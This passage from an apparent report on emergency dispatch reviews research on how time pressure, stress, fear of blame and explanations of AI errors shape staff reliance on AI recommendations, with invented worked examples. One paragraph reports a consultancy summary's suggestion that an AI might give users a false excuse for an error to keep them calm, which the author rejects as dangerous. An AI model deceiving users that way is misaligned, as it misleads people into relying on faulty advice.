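The effect of time pressure on reliance depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Cutting the time before the first decision had no consistent effect on reliance. Cutting the time for revision usually reduced reliance, presumably because people with no time to reconsider keep their first answer. In the alien puzzles, asking for an initial answer also seemed to weaken the timer's effect, with acceptance of flawed advice rising only from 36% to 44%.

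A call-taker who gets an alert after she has coded the call is in a similar position. If she is hurrying because another call is waiting, she will probably stick with her code. Under the same pressure, a dispatcher who sees a recommended vehicle before looking at the map is more likely to accept the recommendation. A centre that checks only whether pressure raises reliance could therefore get opposite results for two systems in the same room.

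Studies that claim to measure reliance don't always do so. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. They expected hurried participants to rely on the AI more, but they reported how often participants attacked, not how often they agreed with the AI, so the experiment can't confirm or refute this. Participants did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time (70.8 versus 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100).

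In a luggage-screening experiment, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino and colleagues also cite it as evidence that hurried people accept wrong advice, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that hurried people rely on advice less. Its clear findings are about performance. When advice came before the inspection, time pressure made performance worse with or without the aid. When advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the people working without an aid. In most cases, people with an aid still did worse than the aid alone.

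Time pressure seems to make a system's mistakes harder to catch. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, participants with 12 seconds detected fewer of the system's errors than those with 25.

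### Several tasks at once, and harder cases

Evidence on workload comes mostly from comparing different kinds of tasks. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to settings where people do several things at once, as Skitka's students did with their joystick and gauges. But the bias also appears when people have a single task, and Rosbach and colleagues think the difficulty of checking the advice may matter as well. On a dispatch floor, a heavier workload also makes advice harder to check. An address that takes ten seconds to verify on a quiet morning may be practically impossible to verify while a caller is sobbing and another line is ringing.

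Complexity should make good advice more valuable, because people's own answers get worse. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes into categories, and an automated aid helped them when the task was difficult. But the task was the same for harder shapes, whereas a complex emergency may involve facts that the software was not designed to consider. This could be why the Israeli ambulance dispatchers used their software less in complex events.

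Swaroop and colleagues split their puzzle-solving volunteers into two halves by how often they accepted flawed advice. Under time pressure, the half that accepted it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came at the start and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half scored about the same either way, and worked faster with the advice at the start. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an average for the whole staff could hide a few people whom pressure affects badly.

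### Acute bodily stress

Stress and time pressure can each occur without the other. To study them separately, researchers use the Trier Social Stress Test, a kind of mock job interview in front of unsmiling strangers that reliably raises cortisol, a stress hormone.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) studied 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Participants took either a stress test or a harmless version of it, then predicted the next number in a sequence with advice from two AI partners. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although the researchers had told participants that both were about 90% reliable. The stressed group had clearly higher cortisol. Participants relied more on the better partner, and stress made no significant overall difference to their reliance.

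The abstract nevertheless reports that stress affected reliance on the better partner. This effect appeared only among the 63 men, and only in those who didn't know they were earning 40 cents for each correct answer. Stressed men who knew about the money relied on the better partner 27 percentage points more than on the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who didn't know. If the result is real, stress makes people worse at telling a good adviser from a bad one unless they have a reason to try, and dispatchers have a much stronger reason than 40 cents. But the result comes from one subgroup in a study that COVID closures had already left short of participants.

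Stress may affect people's stated trust in AI more than their reliance on it. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 people aged 18 to 32 to imagine a mild, moderate or severe COVID emergency and then make choices about life in quarantine. Trust in the AI adviser averaged 3.7 out of 7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they switched to its advice. When choosing supplies for other people, the high-stress group switched more often (55% against 30%), though with twelve people in each group this could be chance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, including one in which higher risk lowered stated trust more than it lowered reliance. A survey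 after a major incident could therefore show a large drop in trust even if system logs show little change in how often staff follow the AI's advice.

Two experiments without AI support the same conclusion. In *Social learning under acute stress*, Cingl (2018) found that stress did not change how much weight 140 people gave to information from others. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski gave 42 students problems of varying complexity and found that higher cortisol went with worse decisions and with running short of time more often. In *Stressed and rushed*, their summary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, they make the stronger claim that stress did little harm without time pressure. A centre would probably do better to look first at time pressure and workload, which it can measure and partly control, than at how stressed its staff feel. However, these experiments all tested a single stressful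 episode, so they can't show how years of distressing calls affect a dispatcher.

### A faulty robot in a mock fire

The best-known demonstration of overtrust in an emergency took place at Georgia Tech in 2016. Paul Robinette and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot in a calm setting, where half of them saw it navigate badly. When artificial smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency minutes later, all 26 followed the robot.

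The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that, in further small studies, people were put off only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some still followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The result is striking, but it is weak evidence about trained staff. Robinette and colleagues acknowledged that participants, many of them young university students, may have sensed that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. All 26 also faced the alarm, so without a calm group for comparison, the study can't show whether urgency made any difference. A dispatcher has a protocol and a job to do, while a visitor in a smoky corridor may have no better guide than the robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation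 Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, notes that many factors remain unexplored and that staging a realistic emergency is hard. The useful finding for a dispatch centre is that people who had watched the robot fail still followed it shortly afterwards.

### What pressure consists of in a police control room

Laboratory studies usually create pressure with a countdown. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, describe the pressure of real calls. They interviewed four experienced call handlers at West Midlands Police in England, asking each to go through a memorable call decision by decision.

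The handlers rarely described time pressure in deciding whether a call was an emergency. Most emergencies were obvious, usually within the first minute, and sometimes from the shouting alone. The effort went into other tasks, such as choosing a "log type" from a long list. The log type determines which form handlers fill in and therefore which questions they ask. One handler said that half the room wouldn't remember the type for an unlawful encampment. Handlers also check the history of the people involved and grade the risk on a five-step scale. If the caller's location is imprecise, they search several systems by hand, which takes their attention away from a caller who may need calming.

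In the categories of the table above, this is mainly workload, with some complexity where log types overlap. A ten-second countdown on a single image reproduces little of it. Rosbach and colleagues make the same criticism of their own countdown, since pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases. Participants in the alien experiment had all the information on the screen from the start, whereas a call handler gets information piece by piece from someone who may be wrong or lying.

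The experiments are most applicable when a recommendation appears in the middle of a call and the handler must respond to it before she can do anything else. They apply least to obvious emergencies, because she has decided what to do before the software has much to offer. Advice could help most in less obvious emergencies, which fall between these two cases. In those calls, she may be too busy with forms and address searches to judge the advice at all. If so, automating the address search could improve her reliance on the separate software that gives the advice.

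Four experienced people from one force can't represent the whole profession, and newer staff may find emergencies much less obvious. Memorable calls are also unusual. The interviews show which pressures exist, but a centre has to use its own records to find out how those pressures affect reliance.

### Comparing busy and quiet periods in the log

The centre can use its log to check whether staff treat advice differently under load. For each recommendation, the centre needs to know how busy the room was, how complex the case was, whether the dispatcher overrode the advice, and whether the dispatcher or the advice turned out to be right. Calls waiting per call-taker is a better measure of load than the hour of the day. Complexity should be measured from facts recorded before the advice appeared, such as the number of patients, and not from call length, which the dispatcher's decision affects.

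In this invented centre, software chooses between two responses.

| Cases | Recommendations | Of these, wrong | Overrides | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, quiet | 800 | 40 | 40 (5%) | 20 (50%) |
| Simple, busy | 400 | 20 | 20 (5%) | 10 (50%) |
| Complex, quiet | 200 | 50 | 40 (20%) | 28 (70%) |
| Complex, busy | 600 | 150 | 120 (20%) | 48 (40%) |
| All quiet | 1,000 | 90 | 80 (8%) | 48 (60%) |
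| All busy | 1,000 | 170 | 140 (14%) | 58 (41%) |

The overall override rate rises from 8% to 14% in busy periods only because those periods bring more complex cases. Staff override 20% of complex recommendations at busy and quiet times alike, so the rise does not mean that they reject the software more when busy.

In complex cases, staff rejected 20% of recommendations on both quiet and busy shifts, but they were worse at telling good advice from bad when busy. On quiet shifts, they followed 22 of 50 wrong recommendations (44%) and rejected 12 of 150 right ones (8%). On busy shifts, they followed 102 of 150 wrong ones (68%) and rejected 72 of 450 right ones (16%). A trial that withholds the advice on both busy and quiet shifts would show roughly how many of those 102 mistakes staff would have made anyway.

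Differences in experience can distort the comparison as badly as differences in case mix. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15, lowered reliance by about 0.06. The gap between the least and most experienced groups was therefore about 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown. If newer dispatchers work most of the busy nights, a difference in reliance between nights and mornings may reflect who was on duty. Shifts also differ in fatigue and in whether a supervisor is nearby.

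Outcomes can mislead as well. When ambulances are scarce, patients wait longer and may deteriorate, so the more urgent choice will look right more often in hospital records from busy periods. A dispatcher may also override a sound recommendation because the vehicle it names has just left, and the centre should count those overrides separately.

Comparing each dispatcher with herself removes differences in experience, and Swaroop and colleagues found that people's tendency to over-rely was stable within a session. But in an earlier experiment of theirs, 159 volunteers alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and once they had worked against the timer, they behaved much the same without it. Dispatchers may likewise carry their behaviour from a rush into the quiet hour that follows, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of pressure. A better comparison is possible when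 a motorway crash brings a sudden surge of calls on an ordinary afternoon. The centre can then compare how the same people handled similar, unrelated calls in the hour before the crash and the hour after it. One crash will supply only a handful of such calls, so the centre would have to pool many surges before drawing a conclusion.

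## Checking whether fear of blame changes reliance

A dispatcher who follows the software more often on busy nights may be short of time, or she may be thinking of the supervisor who will read the log. Psychologists have made opposite predictions about people who expect to justify a decision. Such people may check the evidence more carefully so that they have a good answer ready, or they may choose whatever is easiest to defend, whether or not they think it is best.

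The easiest decision to defend depends on who will judge it. A dispatcher whose supervisors trust the software can protect herself by following a recommendation she thinks is wrong (defensive compliance). If they trust the old protocol and distrust the software, she can instead protect herself by rejecting a recommendation she thinks is right (defensive override). In both cases her behaviour no longer reflects her own trust in the software, so teaching her how accurate it is would probably change little.

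Research on managers supports the second prediction. Managers who have to justify their decisions can favour the style of decision that their own group prefers, such as data for researchers and personal judgement for creative staff. *Do the Right Thing* calls this "policy bolstering". Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who answer to a third party may try to anticipate its preferences about algorithmic advice, and sometimes make worse decisions as a result.

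Both predictions can be right under different conditions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Dispatchers know in advance that the centre records their calls, but they rarely meet the second condition because most of them know what their supervisor thinks of the software.

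### Answering for the result or for the method

A centre can hold a dispatcher accountable for the outcome (whether the patient got the right help) or for the process (whether she asked the right questions and considered the advice properly). If she does all of that and still misses an unusual stroke, she has done well on process but badly on outcome. Outcome accountability may seem harsher, since she can be blamed for bad luck, but process accountability can teach her to produce a tidy record instead of a good decision.

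The evidence doesn't clearly favour process accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their results (outcome accountability), their methods (process accountability), both or neither. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew with time, although process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. In *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) expected process accountability to harm some kinds of judgement and improve others. It did neither, though it changed how confident people felt. But outcome accountability would teach dispatchers less because, unlike forecasters, they often don't learn whether they were right.

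The goal people answer for also matters. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with student volunteers in a simulated cockpit task. Making them accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced automation bias, but accountability for narrower goals, such as speed, didn't bring the same benefit. A centre that questions staff about slow calls but seldom about wrong decisions is therefore unlikely to get more checking, and may well get less.

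### Experiments with students and pilots

Earlier experiments from the same research group had linked accountability to lower over-reliance less directly. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among volunteers in a simulated cockpit who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern in both students and commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

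Imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The link was with how accountable the pilots felt, and the researchers found it only in an analysis they ran afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling careless pilots that they are accountable won't make them check. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Dispatchers probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect.

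The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A dispatcher who explains a decision a week later could easily make the same mistake, so a review needs the recording of the call as well as her account.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable. Accountability may have led students to check the less reliable aid more closely, as the first prediction says. But the error counts don't show whether accountable students rejected more wrong advice or just looked harder at the targets. Each combination of aid and accountability also had only about 13 students.

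In these experiments an authority figure was usually nearby. Wilkins tried to do without one in a computer game where 40 people shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability. Some of these results may be due to chance, since he used eleven measures with 40 people, but expecting an interview can apparently change people's behaviour without changing how accountable they say they feel.

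Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do less. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that the decision was their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to make better choices. A notice that "the dispatcher remains responsible for all decisions" protects the centre, but this experiment gives no reason to think it makes dispatchers more careful.

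### When explanations make people feel less responsible

People can also rely on a system more because they feel it shares responsibility. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, participants who felt this way made more commission errors. A recent experiment suggests that explanations can encourage this feeling.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants to classify prices with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice. These explanations directly reduced that number, presumably by helping people spot mistakes. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led participants to place more of the responsibility on it, and both were associated with accepting wrong advice more often. The researchers found no comparable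 effects on how often people accepted advice that corrected a mistake.

The experiment varied the explanations but not the feeling of responsibility, so the evidence for the second half of this chain comes from a statistical model. People who tend to accept advice may also tend to hold the AI responsible for it. The participants had little at stake, whereas a dispatcher whose name is on the call would find it harder to believe that the software will be blamed instead of her. But if the display lists reasons for a recommendation, she can quote them in her defence.

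### What mock jurors hold against a professional

Experiments test whether following AI advice protects professionals from legal liability. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine appears safer from a purely legal perspective. The main evidence comes from medicine, where researchers ask people to imagine they are jurors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. Her physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate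 Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts appoint physicians as experts in malpractice cases.

Both papers mainly compare accepting a recommendation with rejecting it. But a physician who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, so the comparison mixes blame for rejecting the advice with blame for the unusual treatment. The table instead groups the average ratings by the dose the physician gave.

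| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised the physician's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. The rating was lowest when she did neither. Potential jurors therefore gave more weight to agreement with the software than to normal practice, which creates a strong incentive for defensive compliance.

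By 2023 the benefit of agreeing with the AI had fallen to 0.42 points among US adults. The pattern replicated, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but it was about a third as strong. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as such tools became common. The two samples came from different recruitment companies, so some of the drop may reflect the change of company rather than a change in attitudes. In Germany the benefit was clear only for the standard dose among the public and only for the nonstandard dose among physicians.

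A dispatcher can't infer her own legal risk from these ratings. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and a public employee may worry more about a disciplinary interview than about a court. The experiments also don't account for how likely harm is, because every version ended in harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is confident the advice would hurt her patient should reject it despite the legal incentive.

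Studies of radiologists suggest that how a professional disagrees with AI also affects blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too. In a second experiment, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still saw no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading, and 53% if the radiologist had read the scan twice. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem.

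Jurors were also more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew the software's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a version in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

When an alert appears in dispatch, the nearest equivalent to a second reading is to ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing. The question helps the patient, and the recording would show that the dispatcher took the alert seriously before she set it aside. Here the defensible action is also the right one, which isn't always the case. But a dispatcher could also ask the question as a formality, without listening to the answer, and the log would look much the same.

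### Fears among physicians, ambulance crews and city staff

Few professionals know this research, and they fear blame both for following AI advice and for rejecting it. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". Another didn't know how a written record of accepting or rejecting AI advice would affect a lawsuit. Psychiatrists in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation, but one expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. People who expect blame either way may prefer not to receive the advice.

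The closest evidence to dispatch comes from the crews that dispatchers send out. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians, from basic technicians to two service chiefs. Nine raised liability. One imagined the AI recommending the wrong protocol and said, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it." Eleven feared losing professional autonomy, and nine feared over-reliance and the loss of skills. Two worried that employers would use AI to monitor them or to judge split-second decisions afterwards.

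Several also said that under stress they fall back on their training and protocols. The old protocol is thus familiar as well as defensible, which would make defensive override more likely when the software departs from it. But these were field crews, most of whom had never used AI on a call, and nearly half were basic technicians with an average of 2.4 years' experience. Their answers show that the fear exists, but not whether it would make a crew check the advice, obey it or ignore it.

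*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a pilot of Climate RADAR, a system that recommends protective action during floods and heatwaves. Municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, every recommendation was logged with its time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased staff trust to an average of 4.4 out of 5.

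The rating measures an attitude, so staff who gave the system 4.4 may have followed nearly all its recommendations or overridden half of them, and some of the recommendations they followed may have been wrong. They may also have been rating how safe from blame they felt, because a log can prove that the software gave the bad advice. But a log can also prove that someone ignored good advice, so its effect on how willing staff are to override the system probably depends on which entries their managers read.

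### One call, four possible outcomes

Suppose a man of 60 calls because he has felt dizzy and sick since breakfast. The software recommends transferring him to the nurse line. Most callers like him have an inner-ear problem, but a few are having a stroke. The dispatcher can transfer him or override the recommendation and send an ambulance. Her centre asks staff to explain every override, but reviews a transfer only if somebody complains.

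| Decision | Recommendation | What happens to the caller | What happens to the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Right | A nurse helps him and the ambulance stays free | Nothing |
| Follow | Wrong | His stroke treatment starts hours late | Usually nothing. If the family complains, she can point to the recommendation |
| Override | Right | An ambulance makes a needless journey | She has to explain the override, and the result counts against her |
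| Override | Wrong | He reaches hospital in time | She still has to explain the override |

If a dispatcher overrides a wrong AI recommendation for a stroke patient, she has to attend an interview. If she follows it, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. Even if the reviewers are fair in every interview, the policy would still push her towards compliance, because overriding leads to an interview before anyone knows who was right.

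A rough calculation shows how hard the push can be. Let w be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, and suppose a wrong transfer does 20 times as much harm as a needless ambulance. By the rule already used for cardiac-arrest alerts, overriding is better for callers whenever w is above 1/21, or about 5%. Now take the dispatcher's own interests, measured in units of trouble. An interview costs her 1, and a needless ambulance costs her another 3. A wrong transfer that came to light would cost her 20, but only one in ten does, so on average it costs her 2. If she thought only of herself, she would override when

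2 × w > 1 + 3 × (1 − w)

which requires w to be above 80%. Hardly any dispatcher is that selfish, but anyone who gives some weight to her own position will follow some recommendations that she would otherwise have rejected. If the centre found every wrong transfer instead of one in ten, the 2 would become 20 and her threshold would fall to about 17%.

The policy can also appear to be working. Suppose the software recommends the nurse line 1,000 times in both the month before the reviews begin and the month after, and is wrong 100 times each month.

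| | Before the reviews | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 50 |
| Overrides that were right | 60 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Needless ambulances | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff followed | 40 | 60 |

Total errors fall from 80 to 70, but 20 more callers who needed an ambulance are sent to the nurse line. If sending one such caller to the nurse line does as much harm as sending 20 needless ambulances, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 840 needless ambulances to 1,210. A manager who examines only overrides will miss this increase, because staff override less often and are right more often when they do.

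The opposite policy, investigating only transfers that ended badly, produces defensive override, because a dispatcher can avoid all blame by sending an ambulance to everyone. A widely reported death can have the same effect without any change of policy. Staff at a centre with a case like the Seattle retiree's might stop using the nurse line for callers who would be better off with it. Seattle's assurance that dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty removes one reason to comply, if they believe it, but does not address the fear of being blamed for a transfer that ends badly.

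### Looking for defensive behaviour in the records

The four outcomes also help distinguish careful checking from self-protection. If accountability makes staff check more, they should follow right recommendations more often and wrong ones less often. Under defensive compliance they follow both more often, and under defensive override they follow both less often. In the example, the share of right recommendations that staff followed rose from 96% before the reviews to 99% afterwards, and the share of wrong ones rose from 40% to 60%, which fits defensive compliance. More detailed displays had a similar effect on the volunteers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

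Staff could also follow more advice of every kind because they have come to trust the system more, perhaps after an update. The timing helps to separate this explanation from fear of blame, especially if the centre introduces reviews on some teams a few months before others. A short anonymous survey before and after the change also helps, if it asks staff how accurate they think the software is and what they expect to happen to them in each of the four cases. If their estimates of accuracy stay the same while they follow more advice and expect more trouble for overriding it, fear of blame is the more likely cause.

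The survey has to be anonymous because a dispatcher who fears her supervisor has good reason to hide that fear from him. The explanations staff enter for their overrides are also weak evidence of why they overrode, because they wrote them for the reviewer. A fall in overrides on calls where the protocol itself requires an ambulance would be stronger evidence, since staff had the firmest grounds to disagree on those calls.

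## Checking how people explain AI errors, and how that changes reliance

A dispatcher who learns that the software missed a cardiac arrest will probably look for a reason, and the one she settles on can change how she uses the software on the next call. She may carry on as before if she blames a bad phone line, but stop looking at the software if she decides it can't recognise cardiac arrests. The same error can therefore lead one person to rely on the software too much and another to rely on it too little.

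People respond to an AI error in four steps. They notice it, decide what caused it (the machine, the user, the data or chance), judge whether that cause will last, and then rely on the system more, less or as much as before. Most research on blame for AI errors covers only the second step, so it doesn't show whether people then behaved differently.

### Which errors staff notice

Dispatchers often learn within a minute that a cardiac arrest alert was false, because the caller says the patient is talking. A missed arrest may show up only in hospital records that the dispatcher never sees. The Copenhagen model also produced far more false alarms than misses, so dispatchers there had many more chances to notice false alarms. They could easily have concluded that the model's only fault was raising too many alerts.

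People may also correct an error less fully because it comes from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to an AI rather than a person. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The experts may have overlooked the error, or noticed it and deferred to the AI anyway. The experiment did not measure whether they relied on the AI differently afterwards.

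### One missed cardiac arrest, four explanations

The psychologist Bernard Weiner, who worked mainly on achievement at school, developed the best-known theory of how people explain success and failure. He classified causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it will last) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it). A pupil who blames a failed test on low ability is blaming a lasting cause that she can't control. If she blames it on too little revision, she can expect to do better next time. In Weiner's theory, stability determines what people expect to happen next, while controllability matters more for anger and blame.

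Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed and is gasping. He is in cardiac arrest, but the AI raises no alert and the dispatcher treats the call as a faint. The dispatcher could explain the miss in at least four ways.

| Her explanation | Locus | Stability | Controllability | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't recognise gasping | Machine | Lasts until the supplier retrains it | The supplier can fix it | Take no reassurance from the absence of an alert when a patient is gasping |
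| "I was watching the screen and didn't ask about his breathing" | User | Passes if she changes her habit | She can fix it | Ask about breathing whatever the screen shows |
| The bad line garbled the transcript | Data | Passes, but bad lines will recur | The centre can partly fix it | Take no reassurance from the absence of an alert when the transcript is garbled |
| No system catches every arrest | Chance | Passes | Nobody can fix it | Carry on as before |

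None of these explanations gives her a reason to ignore an alert. The miss shows that a patient can be in arrest without an alert, but it is hardly evidence that the alerts are wrong. If she starts dismissing alerts because of it, one omission error could lead to a series of under-reliance errors.

How much she should change depends mainly on stability. Suppose the software normally misses 15% of arrests, as it did in Copenhagen, but would miss 60% of those with gasping if it had a lasting fault. If q is the probability that it has this fault, the miss rate she should expect when a patient is gasping is

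q × 60% + (1 − q) × 15%

This comes to 19.5% if she puts q at 10%, and 51% if she puts it at 80%. An ordinary miss should hardly change her opinion. If the software had caught 170 of the last 200 arrests, one more miss would lower its record from 85% to 84.6%.

### Treating a machine's errors as permanent

People may expect a colleague to learn from a mistake but expect software to repeat it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites several experiments in which an error reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a person, and an exception in which the algorithm could learn. That exception fits Weiner's theory, because an error that the algorithm can learn from has a temporary cause. Expecting software to repeat a mistake isn't always a bias, because a model that nobody updates may well make the same mistake on the next similar call.

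OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 study in the journal *AI & Society*, describes two experiments on reactions to human and AI errors. Participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The advice was accurate at first, then badly wrong, and some participants then received an apology. After an error and an apology, the weight participants gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Their stated confidence did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human.

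A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. In the weight task, apologies worked better when they gave a cause, especially an external one. A message that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images restored reliance more than one that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. According to the summary, people may assume that an AI's competence is fixed, so an admitted weakness seems permanent. This is plausible, but none of the hypotheses listed in the summary directly tests whether people assume this.

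The two messages are also more alike than they seem. If the AI has never had similar images to learn from, it will probably get the next such image wrong too. Participants apparently responded to where the message placed the cause, but whether the cause would persist should have mattered more. The summary suggests that a false excuse might be acceptable in high-stakes navigation, to keep users calm. In a dispatch centre this would be dangerous, because it could restore reliance on software that is likely to repeat the mistake.

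The best kind of apology may depend on how human the system seems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites an experiment in which accepting blame worked better for a human-like agent, while blaming outside causes worked better for a machine-like one. Staff might therefore react differently to the same error from a talking assistant than from a coloured marking on a screen.

People also judge an AI's errors by how easily a person would have avoided them. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at a task humans find easy took this as strong evidence that it performed poorly overall. That inference is reasonable for a colleague, since a dispatcher who can't recognise an obvious stroke probably can't recognise a subtle one, but software can miss easy cases and still catch hard ones. The Bergen stroke model flagged most of the strokes that call-takers had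 missed, but a call-taker who saw it miss an obvious one might decide it was useless.

### Generalising from one failed algorithm to others

Staff may also distrust a new system because a different one failed. In 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from a failed algorithm than from a failed employee. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap, and in another experiment, scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference.

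Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told some participants that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common, the rating for a second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 without this information. It no longer differed significantly from the rating for a second person.

They also tested an explanation from attribution theory and found no support for it. Participants attributed the algorithm's failure to the algorithm itself more often than they attributed a person's failure to the person, but this didn't account for the extra generalising. However, the questions measured only whether participants saw the cause as internal or external. One asked them whether the algorithm had acted from intrinsic or extrinsic motivation, which makes little sense for a benefits calculator. None measured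 whether participants expected the cause to last, although the idea being tested was that people see algorithmic failures as having more stable causes. Stability could therefore still be part of the explanation.

People are sometimes right to generalise from one AI error. Dispatch centres in Copenhagen and Seattle have both worked with Corti's software, so a fault found in one city would be a good reason to look for it in the other, but a fault in a benefits calculator would not justify checking dispatch software for it.

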